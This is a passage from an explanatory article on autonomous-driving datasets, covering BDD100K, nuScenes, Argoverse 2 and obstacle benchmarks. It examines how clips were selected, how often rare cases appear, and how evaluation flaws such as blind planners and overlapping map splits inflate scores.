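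Much of the later research has looked for ways to avoid labelling bad-weather images. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) credits foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, with significant progress on datasets the model was not trained on. Transfer from Cityscapes to ACDC remains hard in some settings. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026), methods published since 2023 scored between about 37% and 45%. These methods appear to have been trained on only seven Cityscapes classes and scored on all 19 in ACDC, so they had to handle unfamiliar classes as well as bad weather. Their scores therefore don't rule out improvement since 2021.

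### Lost and Found: obstacles staged on the road

Objects that Cityscapes labels as void can be dangerous on the road. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of 25,000 crashes a year caused by road debris in the United States. Finding enough lost cargo by chance would take too long, so the researchers staged it with 37 types of object, including a pallet, a tyre, a football and a child's toy car. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes how the objects lay on streets and in car parks while the recording car approached.

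The dataset has 112 short stereo recordings from 13 locations. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in total, marking obstacles precisely and free road roughly. The test part uses different locations from the training part and contains nine objects that do not appear in training. Because the team staged the scenes, it could include objects of many sizes and materials at long distances. However, it could only include objects it thought of, and successive frames show the same few objects getting closer.

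Pinggera and colleagues tested methods that use the geometry of the stereo images to find obstacles without identifying them. Their own method checks whether a road-like surface or an upright one better fits the two camera views of each small image patch. It could find objects 5 cm high from 20 m away. Over the whole test set, however, it covered only about 40% of the average obstacle with three false alarms allowed per frame.

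SegmentMeIfYouCan later used networks trained on Cityscapes. It first removed the Lost and Found images in which annotators had marked children and bicycles as obstacles, because both appear in the Cityscapes training data.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan: objects outside the 19 classes

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two small test sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 street images collected from the web, each from a different scene and each with at least one object that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The team took 222 of the photographs and reused 105 from earlier work.

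A network trained on 19 classes divides its confidence among those classes for every pixel, and has no output for "none of these". A simple remedy is to treat low-confidence pixels as unknown, but this often fails because networks can assign high confidence to kinds of objects that were not in their training data. Another method also trains the network to assign low confidence to objects outside the driving classes.

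Chan and colleagues compared such methods by varying the confidence threshold. A looser threshold finds more of the unknown pixels but also flags more ordinary ones. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect method scores 100%. Random guessing scores roughly the share of unknown pixels among those evaluated, which is shown in the first column of figures below. The other columns show results from 2021 for networks trained on Cityscapes.

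| Test set | Random guess | Low confidence | Training with outside objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | about 0.8% | 30.1% | 77.9% |
| RoadObstacle21 | about 0.3% | 15.7% | 85.1% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | about 14% | 28.0% | 85.5% |

On RoadAnomaly21, the network's confidence was about twice as good as guessing. To catch 95% of the unknown pixels, it would have had to flag 72% of the ordinary ones too. Training with outside objects reduced the 72% to 15%.

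Even the better method looks weaker when scored by whole objects instead of pixels, because a few large objects can dominate a pixel count. RoadObstacle21 contains 388 obstacles. With a lenient overlap requirement, the low-confidence method missed 255 of them and raised 1,494 false alarms, while the method trained with outside objects missed 136 and raised 151 false alarms. The researchers also set each method's threshold to the value that worked best on the test labels. That is impossible on the road, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would perform there.

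Bad weather is mostly missing here too. The team collected 85 more obstacle images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of the experiments because they differed too much from the training data. RoadObstacle21 itself includes some night and snow scenes. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, a benchmark that combines unusual objects with varied weather.

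Recent tests also measure how a car would respond to an obstacle. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to add hazards to nuScenes scenes, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. It tested seven planners, programs that choose the car's path, on 3,181 edited scenes. The planned paths entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of those scenes.

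The hazards were artificial, though people accepted 163 of the 168 edited scenes they checked. The planners' decisions also did not change the scene, so the test does not show whether a car would have braked as it got closer.

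## BDD100K: one fixed frame from each of 100,000 dashcam videos

BDD100K contains 100,000 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each. Annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of every video, whatever it showed, whereas people chose each image used to calculate Cityscapes scores.

*BDD100K* (Yu, Xian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, and a revised paper followed in 2020. Most of the team worked at the University of California, Berkeley, whose industry-sponsored research consortium, Berkeley DeepDrive, organised the project. The team argued that researchers with their own recording car can't cover many places, seasons and times of day, so it used videos from ordinary drivers who had a dashcam app made by Nexar. The 100,000 videos come from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in populous parts of the United States such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

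### One frame in 1,200

Annotators labelled one of the roughly 1,200 frames in each video, which runs at 30 frames a second. A second frame from the same video would have added much less variety than a frame from another ride.

Annotators drew 2D boxes around ten classes of object, marked lane lines and kerbs, and tagged each image with its weather, type of scene and time of day. They also marked the drivable area, separating the lane where the car had priority from neighbouring lanes it could move into. The two kinds of lane often look identical, so software has to tell them apart using lane markings and other vehicles. In 2018 a network that scored 94.4% IoU for finding the road scored 77.6% for the car's own lane and 59.7% for the neighbouring lanes.

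The 100,000 labelled frames are split into 70,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Two smaller sets have more detailed labels. For the first, Yu and colleagues drew 10,000 clips at random and had annotators label every pixel in one image from each clip, with 2,000 of these images reserved for testing. Weights & Biases' *The Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD110K) Dataset* notes that some of these images have no matching video among the 100,000, so they are not strictly a sample of the main set. For the second, annotators tracked objects throughout another 2,000 videos at five frames a second, which produced 3.3 million boxes.

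BDD100K's fixed frames average 1.2 people each, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes' hand-picked frames, partly because a quarter of BDD100K's images show highways. But BDD100K has so many images that its training set still contains 86,047 labelled people, more than four times as many as Cityscapes.

### The undocumented choice of videos

The tenth-second rule only picks a frame from a video already in the dataset. Nexar's *Introducing BDD100K* reports that drivers had covered more than 150 million miles with the app by the time the dataset was released. If the videos average 20 miles per hour, all 100,000 cover about 22,000 miles, or one mile in every 7,000. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Nexar's announcement gives a rule for choosing the videos.

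Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016) used videos from the same source in an earlier Berkeley paper, *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*. They described a collection of over 10,000 hours and called the data they released "curated", again without stating a selection rule. Their code, BDD Driving Project's *BDD Driving Model*, includes a filtering step, but its output file has "38_60" in its name, which suggests that the step only removed clips shorter than 38 seconds or longer than 60. Whether Nexar or the researchers also filtered the videos by content is undocumented.

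A few facts suggest that the videos are not a random sample of Nexar's recordings. Nexar (2017) named New York, San Francisco and Tel Aviv as home to most of its users, while Yu (2018), in a post also titled *BDD100K*, wrote that the videos came from the United States. If both statements are accurate, someone left out the Israeli drives. The supplement to the revised paper, *BDD100K* (2020), also counts more snowy images (7,888) than rainy ones (7,125), although rain is much more common than snow in New York and the Bay Area hardly gets any snow. Someone may have deliberately selected snowy videos, but it is also possible that most of the recordings were made in winter, or that annotators tagged streets as snowy when the snow had fallen days earlier.

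Another possibility, suggested by their length, is that the clips are recordings of incidents. According to Nexar's *About Us*, a current help page, the app saves a 40-second clip of each incident to the cloud, starting 20 seconds before the event, and leaves recordings of full drives on the phone. MIT Technology Review's *Bad Drivers Are About to Be Outed by a Dashcam App* (2016) reported that the app could already upload video of accidents automatically. If BDD100K's clips were saved this way, most would show hard braking or something more serious at around the twentieth second, and the labelled frame would show the road ten seconds earlier.

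No source connects the two, and later use of the dataset is weak evidence against a connection. For *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017), researchers had to search BDD100K for critical moments by looking for clips with braking in busy areas, and they found 1,435 videos. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives their braking criteria as slowing by more than 1 m/s² or dropping below 2 m/s, which a car does at most red lights. Such mild criteria would have been a strange way to find critical moments if every clip had centred on an emergency.

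### One phone behind the windscreen

The BDD100K team recorded its videos with phones on the dashboard and used no rooftop sensors. In the forum thread *Data collection in different challenging weather conditions* (Modhugu, 2020), Fisher Yu explained that the phones were iPhone 5s behind the windscreen, where raindrops and wipers sometimes block the view. A detector tested on BDD100K therefore has to work when the windscreen is dirty or wet, as it would in a production car with a camera behind the glass.

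Xu and colleagues describe the videos as uncalibrated, meaning nobody had measured each camera's exact optics and position. Without lidar points, annotators could draw 2D boxes but not 3D ones. BDD100K can therefore test whether software detects a cyclist, but not whether it correctly places the cyclist 10 m ahead rather than 15 m. It also can't test anything that happens beside or behind the car.

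The phones also recorded position and motion, though Yu calls the resulting trajectories "rough". The satellite position updates once a second, according to the dataset's forum, *BDD100K*. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. KITTI's positioning unit was accurate to 5 cm under an open sky.

The team gained variety that no single recording car could have supplied in 2018. Of the labelled frames, 52,511 show daytime, 39,986 night and 7,285 dawn or dusk. KITTI and Cityscapes have no night images. The drivers also used many makes of car and mounted their phones differently, so a network can't rely on seeing the same bonnet at the bottom of every image.

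### Training by day and testing at night

With so many night images, Yu and colleagues could measure how much a detector depends on the light it was trained in. They trained the same detector three times, on 30,000 images each time: daytime images only, non-daytime images only, and a random mix. About 85% of the non-daytime images in the dataset show night, and the rest dawn or dusk. The scores are average precision on a scale of 100:

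| Training images | Daytime test | Non-daytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images scored 7 points lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones. Unfamiliar light explains only 1.7 points of that drop, because a detector trained on non-daytime images reached just 25.3 on the same non-daytime test. The other 5.3 points are the gap between the two detectors when each was tested in the light it was trained on, and probably reflect how much harder it is to see anything in a dark phone image. Collecting more night images would not necessarily recover them.

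The network trained on the random mix scored slightly higher after dark than the specialist, even though only about 14,000 of its 30,000 training images were non-daytime, judging by the dataset's overall proportions. Daytime images show objects more clearly, so a network may learn shapes from them that it can then recognise in the dark. But the advantage is only 0.7 points, and the published table does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

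A parallel test gave a less expected result, with a detector trained on city streets scoring 26.5 on non-city images and one trained on non-city images scoring only 24.3. City images probably contain more cars and people, so the city detector had more examples to learn from, and this apparently outweighed the disadvantage of unfamiliar surroundings.

Yu and colleagues also compared weather conditions in the 2018 version of the paper. A detector trained on clear-weather images scored 36.6 on clear images and 34.0 on the rest, a difference they called insignificant. (These scores use a different metric from the later ones.) But of the roughly 35,000 images tagged with weather other than clear, 56% show only clouds and 181 show fog, so the experiment does not establish that detectors cope well with heavy rain or fog.

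Averages over classes also hid larger losses at night for some classes. In the 2018 test, the daytime detector's score for cars fell from 70.1 to 56.7 on images from other times of day, and its score for motorcycles fell from 18.9 to 5.9. Its score for traffic signs, which reflect headlights, fell by only about 4 points.

### Between Germany and the United States

Yu and colleagues also trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and on BDD100K, then tested each on both. These are the 2018 mIoU scores of the larger of their two networks:

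| Training images | Cityscapes test | BDD100K test |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BDD100K | 45.9% | 55.2% |

The network trained on Cityscapes lost nearly half of its score when tested on BDD100K. It sometimes labelled American sky as building and made mistakes with highway signs. It also made errors at the bottom of the image, possibly because the Cityscapes car's bonnet appears there in the training images. The smaller network did worse still, and its score fell from 68.0% to 30.8%.

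When the two networks were compared on the same test images, the BDD100K network scored 25.5 points below the Cityscapes network on Cityscapes, and the Cityscapes network scored 17.3 points below the BDD100K network on BDD100K. By this comparison, the more varied dataset, BDD100K, transferred worse. The BDD100K network lost only about 9 points when it moved to Cityscapes, but its score on its own dataset was already much lower than the Cityscapes network's. Cityscapes also has larger images, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety.

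Yu and colleagues reported that training on BDD100K beat training on Cityscapes for some Cityscapes classes, such as bicycles and trucks. This is probably a mistake, because the class scores in the rows for that test seem to be in the wrong order. Terrain scores far higher than vegetation, the reverse of every other row, and bicycles score above 80%. Such an error would not affect the averages in the table.

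Newer methods have closed much of the gap without training on American streets. *LASA* (2026) reports 55.0% on BDD100K for a network trained on Cityscapes, about what the 2018 network achieved after training on BDD100K itself. The network builds on CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Night is still difficult for the method, which scored 23.7% at night and between 43% and 51% in rain, snow and fog when trained on scenes from the video game GTA V and tested on ACDC.

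### How many rare situations a random sample contains

If clips and frames are chosen without regard to content, simple arithmetic gives the number of rare cases to expect. For a situation present in a share p of all frames, a random sample of n frames contains on average

expected number = n × p

and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a situation appears in 0.03% of frames, the 100,000 labelled frames should contain about 30 examples of it, and the 20,000 test frames should contain about six. The 2,000 pixel-labelled test images should contain 0.6 on average, and the chance that they contain none is 0.9997²⁰⁰⁰, or 55%. The 0.03% rate is illustrative, but it is close to the threshold that Waymo later used to define rare events.

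Some of BDD100K's own tags are nearly as rare. The table's first column of figures gives the actual counts for petrol stations, fog and tunnels, and the other columns give the counts a random split would produce.

| Situation | 100,000 labelled frames | 20,000 test frames | 2,000 pixel-labelled test images | Chance of none in the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative 0.03% | 30 | 6 | 0.6 | 55% |
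| Petrol station | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Fog | 181 | 36 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Tunnel | 206 | 41 | 4.1 | 2% |

Six examples are too few to measure a detector's success rate on that situation reliably, because each miss lowers the rate by 17 percentage points. They also barely affect the total score, since they make up only 0.03% of the test. A test set would need about 333,000 random frames to contain 100 examples on average. Labelling those frames pixel by pixel would take about 500,000 hours at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half each.

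Trains are a real example of this problem. The 100,000 frames contain almost a million cars but only a little over a hundred trains. In the 2018 detection experiments, every detector with published class scores scored zero on trains. The segmentation networks trained on BDD100K scored 0.3% and 0.0% on trains in BDD100K's own images. Networks trained and tested on Cityscapes scored over 52%, which shows that networks can learn to recognize trains when they have enough examples.

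Labelling one frame per video also misses most of the short events in the videos. Suppose the 0.03% situation is a person running across the road, and each crossing lasts two seconds. The videos total four million seconds, so they contain 1,200 seconds of such crossings, or about 600 crossings. About 30 of them appear in labelled frames. The other 570 have no boxes, and anyone who wants them has to search the videos, as the driver-attention researchers did for braking.

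### Whose driving the averages describe

For testing common conditions, a random sample has an advantage over hand-picked images because a detector's average score on 20,000 randomly chosen frames estimates its score over all the driving they came from, with a calculable margin of error. A Cityscapes score can't be generalized this way, since nobody knows how the streets people picked relate to the ones they passed over. Developers can also reweight the day and night scores to match a fleet that will drive at night 10% of the time instead of 40%.

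The estimate applies only to the drives sampled, and app users are not typical drivers. In June 2016 the app worked only on iPhones. Nexar wrote in January 2017 that the app was especially popular with professional ridesharing drivers, who probably spend more time in city centres and work more evenings than most motorists. That could explain why 40% of the frames were taken at night. People who install a safety app may also drive more carefully, or behave differently because the camera is running. Collecting more videos from the same users would narrow the margin of error but would not remove these biases.

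Other sources of dashcam video have different biases. Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) assembled *CROWD* from 36,204 hours of city driving on YouTube, over 30 times as much as BDD100K, covering 238 countries and territories. They note that the clips people share online show collisions and confrontations far more often than ordinary driving does. To correct for this, they screened the videos by hand and excluded crashes, so *CROWD* can't show how often crashes happen either. After BDD100K, Nexar released a collection that focuses on collisions. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) presents its 1,500 clips, which are about 40 seconds long, like BDD100K's, and have labels that separate collisions and near-collisions from normal driving.

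## nuScenes and the Argoverse 2 sensor data: clips chosen by people for interest

For nuScenes and the Argoverse 2 sensor dataset, people looked through recordings and picked the clips they found most interesting, whereas BDD100K's labelled frames come from the tenth second of each video, regardless of what was on the road. Researchers later used nuScenes for planning and online mapping, two tasks its makers had not designed it for, and both exposed gaps in the clips' coverage.

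### From 84 drives to 1,000 clips

Each of the two nuScenes cars carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which together covered every direction. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes two rounds of manual selection. The team first picked 84 drives from a large body of recordings. These drives took place in two parts of Boston and three districts of Singapore, and in total they lasted about 15 hours and covered 242 km, at an average of only 16 km/h. The paper does not give the total amount recorded, so outsiders can't tell how strict this round was.

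The team then picked 1,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, that it considered "interesting". It looked for dense traffic, for example at intersections and construction sites, and for rare classes such as ambulances and animals. It also looked for dangerous behaviour such as jaywalking, manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, and other situations that might be difficult for a self-driving car. It added some clips to widen the range of places, weather and light.

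The team kept more than a third of the driving in the 84 logs, so many of the clips must show fairly ordinary traffic, unless those drives were unusually eventful.

### Labels and make-up

nuScenes has two labelled moments per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m between them. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that software could reliably fill in the intermediate positions, so the low rate saved a lot of work with little loss of accuracy.

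nuScenes keeps an object's box if it contains at least one lidar or radar point, so some labelled objects are hard to recognise from lidar alone. PointPillars, a lidar detector, and MonoDIS, a camera detector, had almost the same mean average precision on the test set, 30.5% and 30.4%. But PointPillars scored only 1.1% for bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser points, while MonoDIS scored 24.5%. PointPillars did better on pedestrians, with 59.7% against 37.0%. Rare classes also appeared more often in MonoDIS's training, which probably explains part of its lead on bicycles.

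The labelled moments contain an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles each. Most come from intersections. Rain is tagged in 19.4% of them and night in 11.6%. If the test set has the same share of night as the whole dataset, about 17 of its 150 clips were recorded at night, which comes to just under six minutes of driving.

Caesar and colleagues tested three detectors on the night and rain clips in the validation set. At night, the lidar detector scored 36% lower than on the whole set, and the two camera detectors scored 55% and 58% lower. Night clips contain few objects, and the metric gives a class zero if the detector never reaches 10% precision and 10% recall, so a few scarce classes may account for part of the drop. In rain, no detector scored more than 10% lower, and one scored slightly higher than on the whole set. But the team tagged a clip as rainy if there were drops on the windscreen,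 even when no rain was falling, so the result is weak evidence about heavy rain.

In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many boxes as the rarest, ambulances, compared with a ratio of 36 to 1 in KITTI. The dataset has 1.4 million boxes in total, so at most about 140 can be of ambulances, equivalent to 70 seconds with an ambulance in view.

The team reduced the nuScenes detection benchmark to ten classes by dropping those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. The dropped classes include ambulances and animals, which people had specifically searched for when choosing clips from the recordings.

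### Argoverse 2: more cities and more classes

The self-driving company Argo AI released Argoverse 2 in March 2022. A program chose the clips for its forecasting dataset using handwritten rules, while people chose the clips for its sensor dataset. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Argoverse 2* that much of driving is boring and that datasets should focus on scenes where current systems struggle. They kept the sensor dataset about as large as nuScenes so that university groups could work with it.

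Argo's employees and interns reviewed recordings from 2020 and 2021 and picked 1,000 clips for the Argoverse 2 sensor data. They looked for crowded scenes, under-represented objects, notable weather, and behaviour such as jaywalking or cutting in. The recordings come from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. The choice of city affects how often rare classes appear, since motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit.

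| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1,000 of 20 seconds | 1,000 of 15 seconds |
| Cities | 2 | 6 |
| Sensors | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | 9 cameras, 2 lidars |
| Labelled moments per second | 2 | 10 |
| Average boxes per labelled moment | 33 | 75 |
| Boxes more than 75 m away | under 1% | about 14% |
| Classes labelled | 23 | 30 |
| Classes evaluated | 10 | 26 |
| Minimum boxes for an evaluated class | 10,000 | 6,000 |

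The boxes around distant objects matter at higher speeds, because a car at 100 km/h covers 75 m in 2.7 seconds. But annotators labelled objects only within 5 m of the area where a car can drive. A person sitting on a porch has no box, and a child running from a garden towards the street gets one only for the last few metres.

Argoverse 2 evaluates strollers, wheelchairs and dogs, which nuScenes does not. Part of the difference in evaluated classes comes from how the two teams counted. The nuScenes minimum for a class is 10,000 boxes, which at two labels per second amount to 5,000 seconds of objects in view. The Argoverse 2 minimum is 6,000 boxes, but at ten labels per second they amount to only 600 seconds, so the nuScenes minimum is about eight times as strict. If the Argoverse 2 test set, with 15% of the clips, contains 15% of the boxes, a class that just meets the minimum has about 90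 seconds there. Six objects could supply that if each stayed in view for a whole 15-second clip.

Wilson and colleagues found that their baseline detector did poorly on these unusual classes "despite significant amounts of training data". For classes near the minimum, the amount may look significant only because each object is boxed so many times. Overall, detectors improved quickly. The baseline's mean average precision over the 26 classes was 0.18, and the best entry the paper lists from the public ranking in December 2022 reached 0.46.

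### People as a selection method

Reviewers can notice an excavator at work or a group of e-scooter riders weaving between cars without needing a rule, and unusual objects like these are the ones a program's detector is most likely to miss. People can also judge behaviour in context. A rule based on position and speed would treat a pedestrian standing at the kerb to wait for a bus the same as one about to step into the road.

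The criteria "interesting" and "difficult for an AV" depend heavily on the reviewer's judgment. Neither paper gives a scoring guide or reports how often reviewers agreed, so, as with Cityscapes, nobody could repeat the selection. Reviewers may also misjudge what is difficult for software. A detector might handle a chaotic intersection in good light but miss a grey trailer against a grey sky.

Choosing clips by interest also hides how often events occurred in the original drives. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nuScenes clips show a jaywalker. The 15 hours of selected drives contain about 2,700 stretches of 20 seconds. If the team picked every stretch with a jaywalker, the share in those drives is 100 in 2,700, or about 4%. If all 1,700 rejected stretches also had one, the share is about 67%. The real figure is surely near the low end, since the team was looking for jaywalkers, but no one can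 confirm that from the dataset. The team also picked the drives by hand, so even the true share would not describe ordinary driving in Boston or Singapore.

The Argoverse 2 documentation describes its data as "not uniformly sampled". This may not matter much when comparing two detectors, provided that both run on the same clips and the difference between them is large. It matters much more when the ranking depends on the mix of situations in the clips, as it did when researchers began testing planners on nuScenes.

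### Planning without cameras

An end-to-end planner takes in sensor data and outputs the path the car should drive. By 2023, researchers commonly tested such planners on nuScenes with open-loop tests. These compare the planner's output with a recorded drive, so its decisions don't affect the scene. The planner predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds. The distance error is the average gap between those positions and where the human driver went. The collision rate is how often the planned path would have hit a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

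In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues built a planner that receives no information about the car's surroundings. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A small neural network predicts six future positions and headings from these numbers.

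This network had an average distance error of 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision measure was also too coarse for such small differences. It divided the road into half-metre squares and wrongly counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

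The command reveals part of the answer, because the test derives it from where the human driver was three seconds later. A sideways shift of more than 2 m counts as a turn. But VAD receives the same command, and even without the command, the blind network's error was 0.35 m, slightly below VAD's.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment more carefully. They removed the past positions from the input because these come from a human driver, not the planner. They also used a finer grid of 10 cm and scored every planner with the same program, since the code released with different planners computed the measures differently, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) also points out.

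Ego status means the car's own velocity, acceleration and rate of turning. Li and colleagues added a third measure, the kerb rate, which is how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The table shows averages over the three seconds.

| Planner | Distance error | Collision rate | Kerb rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, ego status only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
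| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The network without cameras does about as well as the two full planners on distance error and collision rate. Driving straight ahead gives a lower distance error than VAD without ego status, and the same collision rate. Li and colleagues conclude that VAD's planning remains "largely unaffected" when its images are blank, which is roughly true of distance error. But the collision rate rose by more than half and the kerb rate by exactly half, so VAD was making some use of its cameras that the usual measures barely reflected.

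### Why the blind planners did well

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight, where it can usually just keep the same speed and direction for the next three seconds. People picked the clips for interest, but much of what interested them was happening around the car, such as crowds, construction sites and jaywalkers. These scenes are useful for testing a detector even if the car only has to keep going. A turn also takes perhaps five seconds, so a 20-second clip chosen for its turn mostly shows something else.

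The large share of straight driving can change which planner wins. Li and colleagues built a simple camera-based planner and then trained a second version to recognise the road layout as well. These were the collision rates:

| | Going straight | Turning | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without road layout | 0.40% | 2.25% | 0.59% |
| With road layout | 0.91% | 0.78% | 0.89% |

Learning the road layout cut collisions in turns by almost two thirds, but the overall score got worse because turns make up only 13% of the evaluation scenes. At these rates, the version that learns the road layout would have the better overall score if turns made up more than about 26% of the test. The published ranking therefore depends on the share of turns, which nobody chose with planning in mind.

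The kerb rate was one proposed fix, and *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* adopted it for its own nuScenes tests. It catches errors that the other measures miss. UniAD's optional final step, which shifts the planned path away from obstacles, reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the kerb rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, so the car would have avoided other road users by leaving the road. The kerb rate can also mislead. When Li and colleagues gave VAD false data showing that the car was standing still, it planned to stay there, and its kerb rate fell by half while its collision rate rose to about 8%.

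Changing the data may help more than adding measures. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested Zhai and colleagues' planner on a wider range of driving behaviour. The planner had the highest distance error of those compared, and it succeeded in only 1% of scenarios in a closed-loop test, where a planner's decisions change what happens next. *DriveE2E* argues from these results that open-loop tests are still informative when the scenarios are complex enough. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only five planners, and it is easier to identify a very bad planner than to tell which of two good ones is better.

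Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOD-E2E* that nuScenes may not suit complex planning tasks, and their company, Waymo, has built a competing dataset. Other groups have turned to NAVSIM, a planning benchmark made from filtered recordings. nuScenes is still used to train planners. AutoVLA, an entry in Waymo's 2025 challenge, trained on it and two other datasets.

### Mapping streets seen in training

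Online mapping software draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from the car's current sensor data, without a stored map. The nuScenes drives covered 242 km within an area of about 5 km², so the cars passed many places repeatedly. Choosing clips at intersections probably increased the repetition, since a small district has a limited number of busy ones. The makers then divided the data by clip rather than by place.

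*Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that 79.4% of nuScenes validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, whose makers divided the clips at random, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%. This overlap matters less for detecting cars and people, because different ones are there on each visit. Lane markings mostly stay the same, so a network can recognise the buildings and reproduce the map it learned there. In one example, a network drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image.

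The researchers made new splits that separate training, validation and test data by location within the same cities, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each. The nuScenes overlap fell to about 1%. They retrained existing methods on the new splits and scored them by how closely the predicted lines matched the real ones. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-based method on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2 it fell less, from 65.3 to 55.2, probably because that dataset covers six cities and more than three times the area.

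A further experiment gives strong evidence of memorisation. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the new split, which tests it on other streets.

The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, so earlier comparisons between whole systems were mostly sound, but some conclusions about design were not. Training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth had improved its score by 3.2 points on the original split, but it brought no improvement on the new Argoverse 2 split and made no significant difference on nuScenes.

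In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) measured the effect without retraining. They took a network trained on the original nuScenes split and sorted the validation samples by how much of each scene the training data covered. The network scored 87.2 on the 5,295 of 6,019 samples with at least 80% coverage, and 54.0 on the 283 samples with at most 20%. The gap may be smaller for systems that use only cameras, because this network also receives an aerial photograph, which is identical on every visit and makes a familiar place easy to recognise. The 33-point gap is more than five times the improvement Lengerer and colleagues report over the previous best aerial method, though they call it modest at this mapping range.

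### Repaired splits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a single replacement split. *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025) and *MapLightning* (2026) use the one from *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. *D2HDMap* (2026) and Lengerer and colleagues use the split used for StreamMapNet, another mapping method. *MapLightning* puts the remaining overlap in the StreamMapNet split at only 2.1%. Scores from the two splits still aren't comparable, because each tests on different streets.

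*Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) also includes an even harder test between cities, training on Boston and one Singapore district and validating on the other two. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2 when trained and validated on separate areas of this kind.

*Polymap* reported in November 2025 that most mapping methods still used the original split. *ReSMap* (2026) gave results on both kinds of split, including 84.9 on the original, and warned that the original may overestimate how well a method generalises. Reporting both lets readers compare a new method with older ones, but the higher score on the original split still looks better in a summary. Lengerer and colleagues' own method, for example, scores 84.4 on the original split and 54.7 on the geographic one.

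*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset that avoids the problem by design. Its makers picked areas with complex road layouts for validation and testing, and kept the training drives at least 40 m from the validation drives and 50 m from the test drives. They also withhold the maps of the test areas so developers can't train or tune their methods on them.

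## Waymo Open Motion, Argoverse 2 forecasting and nuPlan: clips found by handwritten rules

Forecasting software predicts where the road users around a car will be over the next few seconds. A recording contains the answers for both forecasting and planning, because it shows what everybody did next. If software can follow each road user from frame to frame, nobody has to draw boxes by hand, so datasets for these tasks can run to hundreds of hours, compared with five and a half for nuScenes. At that scale, several companies searched their recordings for clips that met handwritten rules.

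These datasets use rules to select clips because most traffic is easy to predict. *Argoverse* (2019) notes that in a typical frame, most cars are either parked or travelling at a nearly constant speed. A program that assumes every vehicle will carry on as before is right about most of them, so on a random sample it would score almost as well as a much better program.

### Four rules in Argoverse 1

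For the first Argoverse forecasting dataset, Argo AI tracked objects in 1,006 hours of driving in Miami and Pittsburgh. It looked for vehicles that were at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic.

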